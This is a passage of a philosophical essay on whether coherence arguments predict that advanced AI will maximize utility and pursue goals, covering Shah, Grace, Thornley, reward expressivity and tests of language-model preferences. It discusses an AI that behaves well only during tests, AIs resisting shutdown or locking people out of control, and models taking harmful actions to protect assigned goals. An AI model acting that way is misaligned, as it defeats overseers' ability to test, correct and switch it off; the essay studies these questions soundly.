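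Chance causes trouble for the rule even when people's preferences have no cycles. Suppose you give up the appointment to save the child, but someone else gets there first. It is now too late for the appointment, so you can either play golf or go home. Both are worse than keeping the appointment, which you declined, so the rule forbids both. If outcomes include the path instead, you have broken a promise for a good reason and may do either. We could revise the rule to compare whole plans, including what to do if someone else saves the child, but that would make it much more complicated.

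In expected utility theory, history can affect the outcomes but not the rule of choice. If the outcomes don't record what you declined, the same options with the same probabilities have the same expected utilities, whatever happened before. The theory then requires you to choose an option with the highest expected utility, even if a rule that depends on the past forbids it.

When no chance is involved, someone who looks ahead and maximizes expected utility doesn't need the rule. Suppose two remaining options are equally good. If a declined option was better than one of them, it was better than both, and this person would have chosen it. Without chance, then, the rule makes a difference only to someone whose preferences have gaps, which violates completeness, or form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

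We could imitate the rule by lowering the utility of any outcome that is worse than something the agent declined. This is formally allowed, but Gustafsson's principle requires that the agent have a reason to care about what he declined. If you play golf after giving up an appointment, you have a reason to care because someone is still waiting for you. Herb has no reason to care which shares he turned down.

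## The argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what is rational, and writers on AI safety have also used them to predict how advanced AI will behave. Developers will presumably correct a system that wastes money on circular trades until it stops. If expected-utility maximizers are the only systems that never waste anything, the corrected system will be one. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that even a robot twitching on the floor maximizes some utility function. His way of finding such a function is close to the method that made Herb's preferences among shares consistent, and it works just as well for a machine that keeps a moral constraint.

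### The coherence argument

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out the argument for the research group AI Impacts before defending part of it. In slightly different words, the steps are:

1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes make choices that are worse by its own lights.
2. Advanced AI will rarely make such choices, because its developers, its competitors and its own efforts will tend to eliminate them.
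3. So advanced AI will roughly maximize expected utility.
4. Whatever maximizes expected utility pursues goals, in the sense that it consistently makes certain outcomes more likely.
5. So advanced AI will pursue goals. If they differ from ours, it will be dangerous, because it will be better at achieving its goals than we are at achieving ours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's main proponents, argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an AI would have reason to maximize expected utility whether or not academics favour that theory, because the alternatives are self-defeating. He published the article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* states the more general idea that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent preference ordering must be following a dominated strategy, meaning it could have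 done strictly better.

One example in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* is a traveller who, like Maurice, has cyclic preferences. The traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and pays $150 in taxi fares to end up back in Berkeley.

Another example on the same page concerns the independence axiom. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 1, the first preference requires $5 million to have a utility below 10/9, and the second requires it to be above 10/9, so no utility function fits both. Suppose someone with both preferences has the 10 percent chance of $1 million and pays a penny to swap it for the 9 percent chance of $5 million.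 Two ten-sided dice settle the result, and either gamble can win only if the first die comes up 9. If it does, the choice is between a sure $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so this person pays another penny to swap back.

Step 2 can work even if nobody cares about the axioms. Programmers may notice the taxi bills, or a training process may reward the system for avoiding them. Yudkowsky expects only that people will be unable to predict any particular large inconsistency in a highly optimized system, because the system could have found it too and removed it. He allows for exceptions, such as harmless inconsistencies, or a system that gets its power from sheer computation and cannot modify itself. Arbital therefore advises against a safety method that fails catastrophically if the prediction is wrong.

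### Shah's construction

A policy specifies what a system does after every possible history, where a history *h* is the record of everything the system has observed and done so far. For any policy, let

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to each action a system's policy prescribes and 0 to every other action. A system that follows the policy gets 1 at every step. No other policy can do better, however the world turns out, so the system maximizes expected utility. If a robot's policy is to twitch left, right and right again, it gets 3 for doing so, and any other three movements would get at most 2. If an AI always refuses to close the flood gate, leaving it open gets 1 after every history and closing it gets 0. These numbers are the same whether five people are drowning or five million, and whether or not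 anyone is in the channel. An AI that always closes the gate also maximizes a utility function, with the 1 and the 0 reversed.

The formula needs a small change for a system that can end its own run. Suppose an AI has ten steps, and on the second it obeys an order to switch itself off, as its policy requires. It gets 2, one for each action that matched the policy. If it had ignored the order and then followed the policy for the other eight steps, it would have got 1 + 0 + 8 = 9. We can fix this by giving an action a utility of 1 only if it and all earlier actions matched the policy. Ignoring the order then yields a total of 1, which is less than 2, so an AI that lets people switch it off is also maximizing utility.

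This extends the earlier method, which replaced "home" with "home instead of Rome", to whole histories. The traveller's three taxi rides follow three different histories, so each can have a utility of 1, and so can each of the gambler's two pennies.

Shah concludes that step 4 fails, since the twitching robot maximizes expected utility but has no goal in any ordinary sense. The robot has no reason to guard its battery, because Shah's function rewards only the movements that the robot actually makes. A robot that maximized the number of its twitches would guard its battery so that it could go on twitching. The gate example illustrates the same difference. Suppose an AI's policy is to leave the gate open and not to interfere with anyone else, and a colleague is about to close the gate.

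| What the AI does | Shah's utility function | Utility of 1 if the gate stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the gate itself | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it open and lets the colleague close it | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves it open and locks the colleague out | 0 | 1 |

Under both functions, the AI should not close the gate. Only the second gives it a reason to take control away from people, and a constraint on the AI's own acts doesn't require the second function.

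Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight mistake might be assigning 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The fear makes sense for a system with a slightly wrong *goal*, but then we need another reason to think it has goals.

### Snapshots and histories

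A natural objection is that Shah's notion of outcome is uninteresting. If we count only money and location, the traveller has lost $150. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues that it is surprisingly hard to say what should count as part of an outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, including preferences between lotteries that nobody will offer. The prediction about AI, however, concerns a system's observable behaviour over months or years, usually when it does not know the probabilities. Ngo considers two ways to extend coherence to such behaviour.

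The first is to require consistent preferences over states, meaning snapshots of the world at an instant. This rules out the taxi rides, but it also rules out ordinary aims, such as wanting to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand. A snapshot can't show whether this has happened, because records can disappear or be false. Ngo thinks deontologists also care about histories rather than snapshots.

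The flood gate example supports him. A snapshot after the flood might include a body in the channel and a log entry showing that the AI closed the gate. But an AI that cared only about snapshots could do as well by killing someone and deleting the entry as by not killing anyone. "I kill one" is a fact about what happened, so if coherence required preferences to be only over snapshots, nobody could coherently hold a constraint against killing.

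The second way is to allow preferences over entire histories. Such preferences can include constraints, but then any sequence of actions is coherent, because the agent may have preferred exactly that sequence.

Even the first way excludes less than it seems to. The traveller who returns to Berkeley is not in quite the same state as before, being older, remembering the trip and perhaps being sunburnt. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything, and strange enough beliefs about the world can justify almost any action. To exclude such cases, we have to decide which differences matter and which beliefs are reasonable. Ngo therefore stops using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and prefers to talk openly about goals, even though such talk is vague.

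This is a strong objection to deriving the prediction from the axioms alone, but we can still sometimes recognize waste. If we know from something other than the trip that a person wants to save money and doesn't enjoy taxis, then spending $150 on a round trip is a mistake.

### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks step 1, whose defenders often cite "coherence theorems". He examined the theorems usually cited and found none that implies that an agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.

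| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | If preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent them as maximizing expected utility |
| Dutch book arguments | If degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, the agent can accept bets that guarantee a loss |
| Cox's theorem | If degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms, they behave like probabilities |
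| Complete class theorem | If preferences are complete and transitive, an agent avoids dominated strategies only by maximizing expected utility |

The results in the first row don't involve dominated strategies, and the next two rows concern beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting step 1, but it assumes completeness and transitivity, which are a large part of what that step should establish.

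Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap. Thornley objects that they are not theorems, because they rest on debatable assumptions about how agents choose. The argument for completeness, for example, assumes that an agent with incomplete preferences won't follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already declined. An agent that follows this rule avoids dominated strategies, even though it still violates completeness and so doesn't maximize expected utility.

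Shah thinks this overstates the error, since any plain English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions. He also proves a small theorem, that an agent's preferences contain no cycles if it has a price it would pay to move between any two situations and no series of moves takes its money and returns it to where it began. But the theorem assumes something like completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. Thornley seems right that the omission matters here, because an engineer who believes that capable systems must have complete preferences will not try to build one with gaps in its preferences. Thornley thinks such gaps could help to make AI systems that let people shut them down.

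Continuity is even less secure than completeness. The philosopher Adam Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. Suppose an AI refuses to run any risk of killing someone, however small the risk and however many people it could save. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk, and also to avoid a risk of one in a billion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent pays a fixed price for an ever smaller benefit. But the agent doesn't end up with a sure loss, since each payment removes a risk it cares about. An absolute constraint may be too strict, but step 1 gives no reason to think a capable system would abandon it.

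Some researchers would violate continuity on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers how to design an AI that is useful but lets people shut it down. It proposes two utility functions in lexical order, so that the second matters only when options tie on the first. Dreier used the same structure for an absolute constraint on promise-breaking.

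### How much pressure there is

Bales also doubts step 2. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. On a board of three, a majority may prefer X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Carol and Alice). Such boards survive, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit them, or because voting has other benefits. Satisfying the axioms also protects an agent from only one unusual way of losing money, so an investor who satisfies them can still be deceived by a fraudster.

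Consistency also has drawbacks. It can take an infeasible amount of computation to choose exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would. And suppose an AI with cyclic preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, is designing its successor. If it removes the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome. Bales concludes that we should expect at most some pressure towards maximizing expected utility, strongest where exploitation is a serious risk.

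Grace argues against Shah that coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others. She accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function, but says this means only that coherence never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero.

Her main argument is that coherence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on what it does. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but the second will probably move once the couple agrees.

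Grace applies this to an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. We could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases highest. But if the assistant in fact prefers better memberships and lower prices, and has weighed them inconsistently, both it and its builder have a reason to change how it chooses.

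Grace expects such changes to leave a system mostly unchanged but less conflicted. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, so it will usually pursue its aims more effectively and look more goal-directed.

She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the inconsistent choices about the $1 million and the $5 million after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure applies only to things whose choices could frustrate their own preferences. A system that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays faces no internal pressure to change, like the warden who minded killing more on Tuesdays.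 But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change it.

Grace's argument is compatible with most of what Shah believes. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed AI, and he agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot to do useful work. He expects a system with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function someone can write down is likely to be simple. He also accepts that the theorems have content once we know a particular system's resources and preferences. But he denies that we can infer from mathematics alone that an intelligent system is dangerous. We also need a reason to think the system will have goals, and he finds some of the proposed reasons plausible.

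### An AI that keeps a constraint

Suppose an AI controls the flood gate and makes the same choices as the original warden, who counts killing someone as a loss of 50. With five lives at stake, it leaves the gate open when the risk of killing someone is 0.2. This choice maximizes the AI's expected utility, although someone who counts only deaths will think it wastes lives and may expect further training to remove this apparent inefficiency. Obeying the constraint is therefore not evidence of incoherence, so pressure towards coherence gives us no reason to expect the constraint to disappear. If Grace is right that such pressure mostly removes conflicts, it might even make the AI apply the constraint more consistently.

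Other pressures could still remove the constraint. An operator who wants more lives saved may retrain the AI, and a rival without the constraint may win the contract. The AI may also have conflicting preferences about killing and could resolve them by dropping the constraint. But the first two would happen because the constraint works against someone else's interests, and the third depends on the AI's initial preferences.

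We also learn nothing about an AI's goals from the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that an AI has dangerous goals. Some function is certain to fit whether or not it does, so after finding one the probability is

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

It would be different to learn that the AI has its own preferences and has been revising them to remove conflicts, because on Grace's view that makes it more likely to pursue its aims effectively.

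For the same reason, it isn't reassuring that we can write an AI's refusals as a constraint. An AI might leave the gate open in every test because it won't kill, because its motor is broken, or because it is waiting until the tests are over. The policy "leave the gate open during tests and close it afterwards" gets a utility of 1 at every step, as does the policy of never closing it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks how much of an agent's goals and beliefs we can recover from its behaviour, and calls for definitions of both precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them.

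## What gives coherence arguments about AI content

Whatever an AI does, we can find a utility function that fits its behaviour, but only if we may choose the function after seeing the behaviour and let it depend on any fact. If we decide beforehand which facts utility may depend on, some behaviour fits none of the allowed functions. Whether the behaviour of an AI that obeys a constraint on killing fits one depends on which facts we allow.

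### Value placed only on the end

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result of this kind for a simple setting. Time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step the agent sees the complete state of the world and chooses an action, and the two together determine the next state. Chance plays no part, and only the state at time T has any value. An earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it:

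V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where S′ ranges over the states the agent can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a state with the highest available value.

Now suppose the agent can move to either A or B in two situations, and it moves to A in one and to B in the other. If the policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so they are worth the same. The final state the policy reaches from A is therefore worth the same as the one it reaches from B. Such equalities can form a chain, because if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. If the chain includes every final state, the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that policies with such a chain exist, and that any policy without one is optimal for some values that are not all equal.

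One example is an agent that could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. Staying in X when it could reach Y is optimal only if X is at least as good as Y, and staying in Y is optimal only if Y is at least as good as X. The same holds for every pair of states, so the agent's policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good.

The proof doesn't involve trades or money pumps, but it requires that nothing before the end has value. If every step could have its own reward, a version of Shah's construction would make any policy optimal. Wentworth and Lorell compare goals to electric charges. The right arrangement of charges can produce any electric field, but only certain fields are possible in the empty space away from the charges. They think coherence similarly restricts what an agent does at a distance from the things it cares about. A system that makes and carries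 out long-term plans must therefore roughly maximize some utility over the distant future.

A constraint on killing gives value to the agent's own present act, but the theorem is still relevant to an AI that follows such a constraint. According to a reply in the comments on the post, the theorem extends to agents with occasional earlier rewards, but restricts them only between those rewards. An AI that wants a reservoir to be full next spring and also refuses to kill must still plan consistently for the reservoir on the many days when nobody's life is at stake.

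Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem's proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. Another reader in the same discussion objects that they start by assuming values over final states, while a coherence argument is supposed to show that an agent has such values. This objection seems right, so, as Shah argues, we still need another reason to expect an AI to have goals.

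### The storm at the flood gate

Suppose an AI controls the flood gate on two nights. On the first, five people will drown unless it shuts the gate, which would kill one person in the channel. The AI leaves the gate open. On the second night, a storm is about to blow the gate shut, which would again kill one person and save five. The AI could hold the gate open, but it lets the storm shut it.

If we describe only how each night ends, the two possible end states are "five live, one dies" and "five die, one lives". As with the jammed gate, the AI then seems to prefer each to the other, so its choices are optimal only if the two are equally good.

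Even a utility function that is indifferent between the two end states may not fit the AI's choices. Suppose that on the first night the AI would still refuse to shut the gate if doing so also saved a pump, and that saving the pump makes an end state better. Then "five die, one lives" must be at least as good as "five live, one dies, pump saved", which is better than "five live, one dies". But the AI's choice on the second night requires "five live, one dies" to be at least as good as "five die, one lives". No utility function over end states can meet all three conditions.

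A utility function over histories does so easily. As before, each life saved adds 1, a killing by the AI subtracts 50, and any other death in the channel subtracts 1.

| What happens | End state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shuts the gate | Five live, one dies | 5 − 50 = −45 |
| The AI leaves the gate open | Five die, one lives | 0 |
| The storm shuts the gate | Five live, one dies | 5 − 1 = 4 |
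| The AI holds the gate open against the storm | Five die, one lives | 0, or −250 if this counts as killing the five |

Now suppose a log in the control room records who shut the gate, and we count the log as part of the end state. "Five live, one dies" then becomes two end states, worth −45 and 4. The AI behaves as before, but it now maximizes a utility function over end states.

A pointless habit can also count as coherent if the state records it. In an example from the comments on the theorem, an agent chooses prize room A when it comes in by the front door and prize room B when it comes in by the side door, because it likes to go straight ahead. This is inconsistent if only the room matters. But if the state records whether the agent went straight, and going straight is worth 3, the agent is choosing optimally. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, points out that if the agent always starts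 in the same place and no two paths lead to the same state, whatever it does is the best way to reach the state it ends up in. The theorem then excludes no behavior.

The more a record contains, the more it weakens the theorem. After twenty choices between two options, a complete record could divide a single end state into 2²⁰, or about a million, while a record of only whether the AI has killed anyone divides it into two. With the shorter record, the theorem still applies to an AI that lets the storm shut the gate on Mondays and holds it open on Tuesdays, because both days offer the same end states. Broome's justifiers are one way to decide what to record.

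Byrnes also discusses a ledger of past events that nobody can alter. He suggests that if an AI cares about the ledger's final contents, we should say that it has preferences about how things happen and that the ledger is a way of giving it those preferences. This seems the better description of the AI with the log, because that AI cares who kills people, and the log matters to it only as evidence of that.

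The description of outcomes also affects arguments that an AI would probably resist being switched off. Suppose an AI can switch itself off, or stay on and then do one of two things. If every ranking of the three end states is equally likely, the best one requires staying on in two cases out of three. But suppose utility depends instead on the sequence of commands the AI issues, including commands issued after it is off, which have no effect. Two of the four possible sequences begin with switching off, so the AI should stay on in only half of all cases. Whether most utility functions favour staying on therefore depends on whether they rank end states or command sequences. Neither fraction is a forecast, because training doesn't choose utility functions at random.

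### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presents a different theorem that also starts from a fixed, finite set of outcomes. An agent is consequentialist if its choice depends only on the list of lotteries over those outcomes that its possible actions would produce. It is reflectively stable if, when choosing a successor to act in its place, it picks one that would bring about the same results as it would, whenever one is available. The theorem is that a consequentialist agent is reflectively stable if and only if it maximizes expected utility.

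A more worrying test comes when an AI with a constraint must choose which of two successors will control the gate tomorrow. One would shut the gate, killing one person and saving five. The other would leave it open, as the AI itself would. If the AI counts only its own killings as a loss of 50, the first successor is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and the second is worth 0, so it should choose the first, which doesn't keep the constraint. If it also counts killings by successors it has chosen as a loss of 50, the first is worth 5 − 50 = −45, so it should choose the second, which does. Whether "by me" includes "by a system I chose" therefore matters a good deal for an AI that will help design other AIs.

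### What a reward can express

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which teaches a system to maximize its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the standard version, rewards are Markov, meaning they can depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. A Markov reward can therefore depend on more than the end state, but not on the whole history.

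The AI in the storm example is easy to accommodate, because a reward can depend on the action. We can penalize shutting the gate with someone in the channel and not penalize letting the storm shut it. But the system will add up its penalties over time. Suppose Sylvia can keep either a promise to César now or two other promises next week. If the penalty for each broken promise is 50 and next week's rewards count 0.9 times as much as today's, the penalty is 50 for breaking the promise to César and 90 for breaking the other two, so a system trained on this reward would break the promise to César. Discounting alone could reverse this only if next week's rewards counted less than half as much as today's, and the system would then undervalue everything else about next week too.

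*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one of the paper's definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it by ranking every acceptable policy above every other policy. No Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, or the task of taking a certain action in exactly one of two states.

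The second example resembles the case of the two skiers, where an agent with capped benefits should shoot exactly one. Suppose the skiers appear one after the other, and the state doesn't record whether the agent has already shot someone. Let shooting the first skier add *x* to the total reward and shooting the second add *y*. Both *x* and *y* must be positive for either shot alone to be better than none. Shooting both then adds *x* + *y*, which is more than *x* or *y* alone, so no Markov reward expresses "shoot exactly one".

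Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) later pointed out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. If the state recorded whether the agent had already shot someone, a reward could express the rule about the skiers.

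In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a reward can rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. This standard is stricter than asking only whether some reward makes a given policy optimal. Such a reward exists for any policy that isn't random and depends only on the current state, and showing this is almost as easy as Shah's construction. Under the stricter standard, the ways of encoding a constraint differ considerably.

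| Encoding | Can a Markov reward rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|
| Fixed disvalue for each killing | Yes |
| Lexical priority for avoiding killings | No, except in degenerate cases |
| Limit on the expected number of killings | No, except in degenerate cases |
| Cap on the total value of lives saved | No, if the state doesn't record how many the agent has saved |

The first row follows from the definition of a reward, because a fixed disvalue is a penalty added to the system's other rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that when a task combines several rewards, a single reward can replace them only if it is a weighted sum of them. A weighted sum can't express a limit on killings. Suppose a system may kill at most 0.1 people on average and should otherwise save as many as possible. One policy saves five people and kills none, another saves six and kills 0.1, and a third saves eight and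 kills 0.2. The second should rank highest, but no weighting puts it there. If each life saved counts as 1 and each killing as −*w*, the second beats the first only if *w* is below 10, and it beats the third only if *w* is above 20.

The last row concerns the formula 100(1 − e^(−*n*/10)), which gave saving *n* people a value that never reached 100. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can turn a total into an exponential function of that total, as long as each step's reward counts at least half as much as the previous step's. Intuitively, this is because the value of the next rescue under this formula depends on how many people the agent has already saved, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state records it.

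They also consider instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any particular environment, some ordinary reward has the same effect, but no single reward works in every environment. Maurice's cowardice is similar, because staying home is cowardly only if he could have gone mountaineering. Someone could write a reward that suits one travel agent's offers, but it might not suit another's.

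Developers can still train a system to keep a strict constraint. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms that handle lexical priorities and limits directly, without combining everything into one reward. But the arguments above affect how a developer should translate a written rule into a training objective. Suppose the rule is that an AI must never help anyone make a biological weapon. A penalty for helping limits the AI's own acts, as in the storm example. A reward for keeping the number of such weapons low would instead give the AI a goal, and could lead it to help make one weapon if that prevented two. If the rule has no exceptions, lexical priority fits it better than any finite penalty, though lexical priority has trouble with tiny risks.

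### Do language models have coherent preferences?

These results are about possible agents, but researchers have also tested the preferences of actual language models, and they too had to decide what to count as an outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, and fitted a utility to each description. Unlike Shah's construction, the fit could easily have failed, because the 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs and each description must have the same utility in every pair.

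In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would have produced cycles in 25 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries by their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the models rank states of the world fairly consistently. It doesn't show whether they would keep a constraint, because a description of a state usually leaves out whether the model brought it about.

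Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent the models are. They turned 100 of the descriptions into ladders of seven versions, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, twenty times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing the ladder statement should never fall as the statement improves. On average, across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5 percent of the comparisons, and the best configuration reached 80.1 percent. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97 percent of the time.

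The test is strict, since one fewer choice out of twenty at any step of the ladder counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues also found that choices followed the ladders closely overall. Their results are compatible with an approximate utility function but count against relying on its predictions for small changes. Larger models did not do consistently better. Without reasoning, the mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 reached 54.1 percent and the largest 41.3 percent.

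Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether cycles in models' preferences are just noise. In one task, they asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to kill a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred killing the old woman to killing the athlete. No single ranking with random errors could explain the overall pattern of cycles, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Similarly, a board's majority votes can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent.

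Chawla and colleagues suggest that models contain plural preferences. But several rankings were also needed to explain some models' answers about which of two cities has more people, a question with only one correct ranking. Cycles in a model's answers may therefore come from how it handles comparisons in general rather than from conflicting values.

Even a consistent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4 percent of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece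 76.8 percent of the time.

The models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. That work beat work done for no particular cause only 40.5 percent of the time. Either a constraint against helping to cause harm or a dislike of the harm itself would explain this.

### Tests that include the act

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, come close to testing the storm example. They wrote 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions with the same two possible results but different defaults. In one dilemma, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version the friend is waiting for your instruction, and in the second the friend will do it unless you intervene. A model that chooses only by the result should act in one version and not in the other.

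Eight models chose not to act in both versions of a dilemma, at rates ranging from 6.3 percent of dilemmas (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55 percent (Gemma 3 12B). Within each model family, the larger model did this less often. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, but the AI in the storm example would give the same pair of answers because of its constraint. Whether the answers are biased depends on whether the description of an outcome may include who acted.

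Other cases could distinguish a preference for inaction from a constraint on killing. Lee and colleagues mention a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not schedule the same operation itself. Arranging a useful operation violates no ordinary constraint, so a preference for inaction explains this better than a constraint on killing, which predicts inaction only where acting would kill.

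In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of up to 26 billion parameters on 90 dilemmas in which each action had definite consequences. Unless instructed otherwise, nine of the ten prioritized avoiding direct harm to someone over reducing total harm. The outcome descriptions include the act, so the models' choices can reflect a constraint on acts. However, Singh and colleagues count a refusal to answer as choosing to do nothing, so a model that merely avoids the question may seem to follow a constraint.

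Models may also act differently from how they say they would. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), models facing the same conflict between a goal and avoiding harm chose the harmful option more often when they could carry it out with a software tool than when they only had to state a choice. Questionnaires may therefore make constraints look stronger than they are.

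To find out which encoding fits a model, an experimenter would also need to vary the probability that the model's own act kills someone. The lotteries Mazeika and colleagues used instead vary the probabilities of states of the world, such as a 50 percent chance of $100. In the flood gate example, three of the earlier encodings imply quite different limits on the risk an AI should accept.

| Lives at stake | Fixed disvalue of 50 | Disvalue of 50*p*² for a risk *p* | Capped benefits, disvalue of 1,000 |
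|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.086 |

How fast the limit rises is more informative than any single limit, because changing the 50 or 1,000 would move a whole column up or down. When the number of lives doubles, the limit doubles in the first column, rises by about 40 percent in the second, and rises by less and less in the third. The experimenter could then repeat the questions with a storm about to shut the gate and the AI able to hold it open. If the limits stayed the same, the model would not be treating its own killings differently from deaths it fails to prevent.
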